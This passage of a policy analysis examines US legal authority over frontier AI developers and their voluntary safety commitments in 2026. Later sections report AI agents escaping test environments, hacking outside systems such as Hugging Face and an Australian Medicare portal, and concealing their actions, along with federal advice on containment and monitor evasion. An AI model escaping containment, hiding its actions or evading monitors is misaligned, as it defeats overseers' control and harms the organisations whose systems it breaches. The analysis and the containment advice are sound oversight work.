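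The president would have a better case for ordering a developer to immediately shut down a model that was already attacking hospitals, since Jackson accepted that emergencies can matter where Congress has been silent. A routine review of every new model would be much harder to defend on that ground. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to license models.

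### The Defense Production Act

Truman had the Defense Production Act in 1952, but his lawyers called its procedure for taking property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Act has changed a good deal since. The parts that matter most for AI are Title I, which lets the president direct production, and Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry.

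Biden's 2023 order used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs and safety tests. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier doubt that the Act would support compulsory vetting. They describe Title VII as a way of finding weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war, and could not find a clear basis for making a company hand over a model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal think tank LawAI, lists the Act among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that a thorough system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

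No court ruled on Biden's reporting rules before Trump revoked them. They were probably easier to defend than compulsory testing, because requiring a company to report what it has found is close to what Title VII was written for. The link to national defence has also grown stronger since 2023, as the Pentagon has put frontier models into its own systems. Requiring a company to give the NSA a working copy of a model is a different kind of demand, and Title VII offers little support for it.

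Title I is much more forceful. It contains two powers:

- **Priority.** The government can move its orders ahead of other customers'. Officials use this routinely, including for software, and a developer could hardly object to it.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government used this power to ration metals during the Korean War and has rarely used it since.

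On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two things Hegseth might have wanted.

Hegseth might have wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, and the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president sees fit is very broad. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone, and Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject a government order for an item it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government.

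Or Hegseth might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, which looks much more like demanding a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to support in one case. The FBI relied on a law that fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. But Anthropic could also argue that its training decisions are expression and that the government cannot make a company express values it rejects, a question courts have not settled.

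The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Rozenshtein wrote that the latest extension ran through September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump used part of it on October 22, so his administration evidently considers it still in force. A rule for developers based on the Act would depend on Congress regularly renewing the Act as well as on the president's support.

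### Emergency powers after the tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president block or ban many dealings with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Biden's 2023 plan for reports on foreign cloud customers drew on this power. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) takes its definitions of cloud services from an emergency order on foreign hackers that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office.

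In February 2025, Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to put tariffs on imports. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the deciding question was whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, found no federal statute in which "regulate" includes that power. In IEEPA, the word appears alongside eight other verbs, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", none of which refers to raising revenue.

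The ruling does not affect the parts of IEEPA that matter most for AI. Roberts accepted that the Act's other verbs let a president sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A president could therefore still use the Act to stop an American developer from serving a Chinese military laboratory, but would struggle to use it to control what a developer sells to Americans.

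Part of the reasoning in the tariff case could make it harder for a president to go further. The government had argued that, since IEEPA lets the president ban imports, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress had listed. A government lawyer might argue that the power to ban a model's export includes the milder power to demand 30 days of testing first. A court could answer that inspecting a product and banning its export are different kinds of act. The government's argument has some support, because the government often attaches conditions to export licences, but the tariff case weakens it.

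The justices also limited a precedent that presidents often cite. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let Jimmy Carter suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although IEEPA did not authorise it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar acts. In 2026 the justices called that decision "exceedingly narrow", so a president who argued that Congress had silently accepted his control of AI could not rely on the case.

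IEEPA's Berman Amendment also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, exchanged with foreign countries, and a model's answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for restricting a model than export-control law, although the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

### Whether export-control law reaches an online model

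Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. The Act lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. BIS has regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found that the letters were not new but called the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States.

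The letter's legal citations did not match that breadth. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. It also cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better.

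Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether the rule applies to an online model depends on what the government thinks the user has received. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities.

A model's weights are the clearest case of technology, because they are the model itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, because the model runs on the developer's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and some of them might be the people best able to fix the fault that worried the government. Biden put certain model weights on the export control list in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it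 would drop his rule, and it formally deleted the control on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That listing would have given the administration its strongest legal basis.

Export rules define technology to include information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer could count as a controlled export if it explained to a foreign user how to build part of a missile guidance system. This theory is plausible, but it would support restricting only particular answers, and Commerce restricted the models as a whole. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make.

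**Access.** Commerce actually restricted access, which is the hardest of the three to defend. A user gets replies to questions but never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could answer that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese developers have done this to its models. Harvard Law Review gives a good counterexample from ordinary software. Programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

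Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also use an exception for software already widely available to the public. This seems hard to combine with Anthropic's better argument, that users never receive the model, because Anthropic would then not have distributed it to them.

The government's earlier position complicates Commerce's case. BIS has said in several advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers don't cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). BIS had pressed for the bill, and a court could reasonably ask why, if Commerce already had the power. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

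In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers without waiting for the bill. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It stops Chinese companies from renting access to chips in other countries that they could not import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and a departure from the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing. The rule doesn't regulate people who use a chatbot. But if courts accept that export law covers renting a chip's computing power, Commerce will find it easier to argue that it also covers using a model.

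Harvard Law Review has the better argument on the text of the rules as they stood in June. But a court might never decide the question in that form.

### How far a court may review an export order

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's power. But Congress exempted export controls from that law's rules on public comment and court review. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted so far outside its powers that the order is void.

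Claims that BIS exceeded its powers are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in China's Xinjiang region challenged BIS for restricting its access to American exports over forced labour. It argued that the export law did not allow restrictions for human-rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

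The *Changji Esquel* test matters more than the finer points about cloud services. In an ordinary case, a judge would decide which reading of "release" was better, and Commerce might well lose. Under this test, Commerce can win with a doubtful reading as long as no statute clearly rules it out. *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, probably won't help a developer much, because it rested on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to export controls.

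Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). Legion argues in its complaint that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as quoted in Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, a week after Legion sued, so even a fast court would have had little time to act while the model was offline.

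Penalties also discourage a developer from ignoring an order while disputing it. Someone who wilfully breaks export law faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum under Title I of the Defense Production Act is one year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

### Federal purchasing power

The government can choose its suppliers much as other customers do, and it can attach conditions to what it buys. In July 2025, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. Neither instruction restricts what a developer sells to other customers.

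The government can also exclude a supplier, and courts have reached different results under different statutes. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the use of one of them unlawful. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its limits. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of the other law. According to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Congress wrote that law more broadly, to cover anyone capable of denying, disrupting or manipulating the technology.

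Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The result depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

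The majority's reasoning could affect other companies too. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could treat any of them as a supply-chain risk if it disliked the refusals. This gives the Pentagon considerable influence over how companies design models for military use. But the exclusion covers only the department's systems and its contractors' work for it, so a developer that can do without military customers can keep its safeguards.

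Courts have also resisted presidents who use contracts to regulate companies' wider conduct. In 2021, Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement, mostly because they doubted that a law on efficient purchasing allowed a public-health rule. A president who told contractors to submit every new model for review, including models they never sell to the government, would face a similar objection.

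### Constitutional objections to licensing

A licensing rule would face objections even if the president could point to a statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyse rules that require government approval before a developer trains or releases a model. They think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights.

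The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence. He argued that this was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A district court agreed that his source code was speech. The case ended without a Supreme Court ruling, and Mark and Scher report that courts have since considered how much a program expresses ideas and how much it performs a function. A licence based on a model's hacking ability would target what the model does, so it should be easier to defend than one based on what the model says.

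Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out fair procedure for film censorship, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban, and get a prompt ruling. If judges applied those conditions to AI, Commerce's June letter would fall far short, because it set no deadline and offered no hearing. Even the FRONTIER Act might not meet them, since it could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the facts. Classifying AI research would be even harder to justify, because the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

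The other main objection is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court used it in 2023 to stop Biden from cancelling student loans under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan terms. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency discovers a major new power in an old statute. A licensing system for frontier AI based on a 1950 law about factories would fit that description well. Legion makes the same argument against Commerce's use of export law.

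The major questions doctrine is less certain than it sounds, because only three justices, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on it in *Learning Resources*. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson ruled against the tariffs on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The three dissenters thought IEEPA allowed tariffs. One of them, Brett Kavanaugh, had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. A president would surely describe a rule on AI hacking as a national security measure.

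A challenger would still have two ways to win. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might reject a licensing rule because Congress had not clearly permitted it, and Kagan's group might reject it because the Defense Production Act mentions priorities, contracts and information but not approval of new products. A challenge would be harder under export law. Congress plainly allowed BIS to require licences, so the dispute would be about who needs one.

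### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

Officials can often get what they want without using any of these powers. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth didn't need to win in court because a believable threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The Supreme Court has limited such pressure in cases about speech.

In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from harmful books. It could not ban anything, but it wrote to a book distributor listing titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the books. He returned them to the publishers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission had issued no order.

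In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's suit against Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, to go ahead. The NRA alleged that, after a school shooting in Florida, she had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not threaten to use their legal powers to punish or suppress speech. Judges can consider the official's tone, whether the official had power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

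A developer could meet some of these conditions easily. Commerce controls its export licences, and after June no company would take a request from Commerce lightly. The hard part would be showing that officials were trying to suppress speech. If officials wanted a model delayed because it could break into banks, they could say their concern was what the model does. The two Anthropic cases show how much depends on motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it. In the case under the other statute, the appeals court thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

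*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would therefore help most against a president who wanted models to avoid certain opinions. They offer less protection to a developer that delays a launch after a phone call from the government. Such a call is also hard to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a final decision by an agency.

### Whether courts would stop a mandatory scheme

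Just Security argued that the June order alone could not support licensing. It predicted that courts would "immediately" block any such attempt and that even justices sympathetic to Trump would not rush to approve it. *Youngstown* and the tariff ruling support that prediction. If Trump simply declared that no frontier model could go on sale without the NSA's approval, he would probably lose in court, and a judge would probably suspend the rule before the case was decided.

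Commerce's action against Anthropic ten days after the order is consistent with Just Security's prediction, because Commerce cited a statute. But it means developers have less protection than the prediction suggests. A president who wants to stop one model can use an export law that courts barely review, and the developer will probably comply before any judge rules. A general approval system, by contrast, would give many companies reason and time to sue.

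Export law still can't replace a licensing system, because it doesn't let officials demand a model for testing or stop a developer from selling to Americans. Commerce's order did stop sales to Americans, but only because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans under a similar order, though it would lose its foreign sales and some of its own engineers would lose access to the model.

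The table shows what each power can force a developer to do.

| Power | What it can compel | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president's constitutional power | Work by federal officials, such as building a benchmark; nothing from a developer in ordinary times | Firm over officials; very weak over companies |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for government orders; possibly a contract on the government's terms | Firm for priority; untested for new terms; weak for retraining a model |
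| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Information about a company's work, such as test results | Fairly firm for one-off surveys; disputed for regular reports; weak for handing over a model |
| Export Control Reform Act | A licence before foreign nationals receive controlled technology | Fairly firm for weights; doubtful for online access, but courts can review it only narrowly |
| IEEPA | An end to dealings with particular foreign countries or people during a declared emergency | Firm for sanctions; doubtful for a model's answers; very weak for sales to Americans |
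| Federal purchasing | Contract terms for companies that sell to the government | Firm within the contract; weak for a company's other business |

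## Whether AI developers keep voluntary promises to the government

Officials have few clear powers over AI developers, so most of what they learn about frontier models comes through voluntary promises. Companies have made these promises to the White House since 2023 and to CAISI since 2024. The leading developers have kept many of the promises that outsiders can check, but outsiders can't check several of the most important ones. The worst incidents of 2026 began during internal tests, which the promises hardly covered.

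### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the government in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made the same promises that September, and Apple did so in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. On the day the first companies signed, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

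Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the promises, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

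The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The table shows the scores of the best-known developers beside the promises they made later.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Score at end of 2024 | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | Since 2024 | Signed |
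| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | Since 2024 | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | Since May 2026 | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | Not listed | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | Not listed | Signed |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | Since May 2026 | Signed |

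Companies did best on promises that cost them little or helped sales. All 16 had described what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Companies averaged highest, at 92%, on marking AI-made content, but half earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still better than on any other promise.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero out of three, and none scored three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each and Google and Amazon got at most one each. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly train models, so the promise barely applied to them.

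The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, based on their testing agreements. They were also the only companies to red-team their models for every risk the White House listed.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company that guards its model weights well may not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the scoring is also generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

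It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect companies promising to do what they were doing anyway. They wanted future promises to be specific, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. For example, they suggested that companies report after six months what they had done about each promise.

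### Testing agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let the body now called CAISI examine their models directly. On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs to match Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

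These agreements give federal testers access that customers don't have. CAISI said in May that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its defences. Staff from several agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access is probably the best evidence that voluntary promises produce something useful, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to let the government examine an unguarded version of its best model.

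The effect of the testing is less clear. In its announcement, CAISI mentioned "voluntary product improvements" but described none, and it did not name any of the models in its 40 or more evaluations. The clearest case of a changed release came that June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The government had requested the limit, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, but neither side published a test result to explain why.

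The agreements also depend on developers trusting the centre, which no statute protects. The Associated Press said in November that the centre's officials had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A developer in a dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, could reasonably hesitate to give the centre a model without safeguards.

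### Reviews under the August framework

Since August 2026, developers have also been able to offer models for review under the voluntary framework. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes to the company's safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. The framework doesn't oblige either side to disclose a review, so outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to announce.

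A review that ends without changes may mean that the safeguards were good, or that officials found little in the time they had. Without published results, an outsider can't tell which.

Reviews of this kind also come late in a model's development. Before the government reviewed the finished Astra model, an experimental version had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately.

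### What the promises missed

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, Yeni Şafak reports. They communicated with one another and tried to conceal their actions. In June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

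Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino recounts that Meta had also disclosed a case in which a model got out of its test environment.

These incidents began during testing. The 2023 signatories had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, but no one had promised to contain the tests, so a company could be keeping its promise when its agents escaped. CAISI described its agreements as covering the evaluation of models, which may not include inspecting the systems on which developers run their own experiments.

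The 2023 promise to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments is more relevant. OpenAI made that promise to the US government, so its silence towards Australia did not strictly break it. But a delay of about three months is hard to reconcile with the promise's purpose.

OpenAI had also missed one point out of 30 that looks more important in hindsight. Wang and colleagues found too little evidence at the end of 2024 that the company gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety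 commitments*, company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The missed point didn't predict the hacking, but it was an early sign of a problem in the relevant part of the company.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra in none (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). This is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. OpenAI also both designed the test and trained the model.

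OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. Duball reports that an advocacy group and a law firm filed it in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law, arguing that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to secure their tests, which voluntary promises have not provided.

### The Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it after talking with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president the week before, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but their companies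 did not sign.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
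- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure that problems are fixed

The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. It also applies during training, which the June 2026 order barely touches, so on paper the Accord covers the stage when agents had been escaping. The signatories were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

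Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that mislead their customers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one.

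The Accord has most of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 promises. It does not set a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Weak controls could therefore pass, as they could in the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit.

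The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same, but David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports. The text allows both readings. The companies committed themselves to the four layers whether or not a law requires them, and accepted that it "may make sense" to write them into law over time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

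### Federal advice on agents that escape

The signatories had promised to stop their models from hacking other systems but had not agreed on how. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended ten detailed practices for organisations that train or test AI agents.

The agencies first defined an "SI control incident," according to The National Law Review, as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies don't treat that as a control incident, because somebody did instruct the agent. They also defined a near-miss, so that companies can learn from an escape that almost happened.

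They assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any mistake in their surroundings, so they advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs, route its connections through a monitored gateway and keep the monitoring system out of its reach. Developers should also plant "canaries", tripwires that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, the developer should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and tell anyone whose systems the agents entered. Before restarting, it should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.

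One piece of advice is that when an incident happens during training, developers should avoid recovery steps that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, a model that gets a penalty whenever a monitor catches it might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

This advice fits the 2026 incidents well. Pausing similar agents matters when 700 of them are working together, and a company that followed the advice on telling affected parties would have contacted Australia much sooner. But companies are free to ignore the advice, including the part about notifying the government, except where existing law already requires them to report.

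The practices may gain some force through the courts. The National Law Review analysis predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. The agencies say the document isn't legal guidance, so a judge could give it little weight. Still, a company that let an agent escape would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored published federal advice on preventing that.

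### The December deadlines

For two months the Accord had no timetable. On December 3, the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six signatories and agreed on dates with them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has committed to:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls
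- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The dates make a broken promise easier to spot. A company without an auditor on December 31 has broken its promise, whereas nobody could say on what day a company had failed to "empower" its safety team under the 2023 commitments.

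The auditors must be in place a month before the companies need minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each company can decide what counts as the minimum. The companies could easily make their standards comparable by adopting the October practices, but they have not committed to that. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

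### Proposals for agreed limits

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed going further than the Accord. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on November 30 because they feared that careful companies would lose ground to careless ones. That fear helps explain why, since 2023, companies have been readiest to promise things that don't slow them down, such as describing their models, hiring auditors or letting officials test a model while their own final checks continue. A limit on capability would cost them revenue, so it would probably last only as long as their main competitors kept to it. Rivals that agree to slow down may also face antitrust problems, which is one reason to involve the government.

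The delays that Amodei promised the same day for Anthropic's own pretraining and research are narrower, and the company can carry them out without anyone else's cooperation. They are also more exact than anything in the 2023 commitments or the Accord. But only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pretraining, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay is unless an auditor with access to the company's plans confirms it.

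## What happened when the government put pressure on developers in 2026

Developers can easily keep voluntary promises while they and officials want the same thing. In 2026 the two sides disagreed openly over Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Although both companies wanted to keep selling, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court.

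### Distrust before the Fable 5 launch

Officials were already worried about who was using Anthropic's strongest models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust, and *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point.

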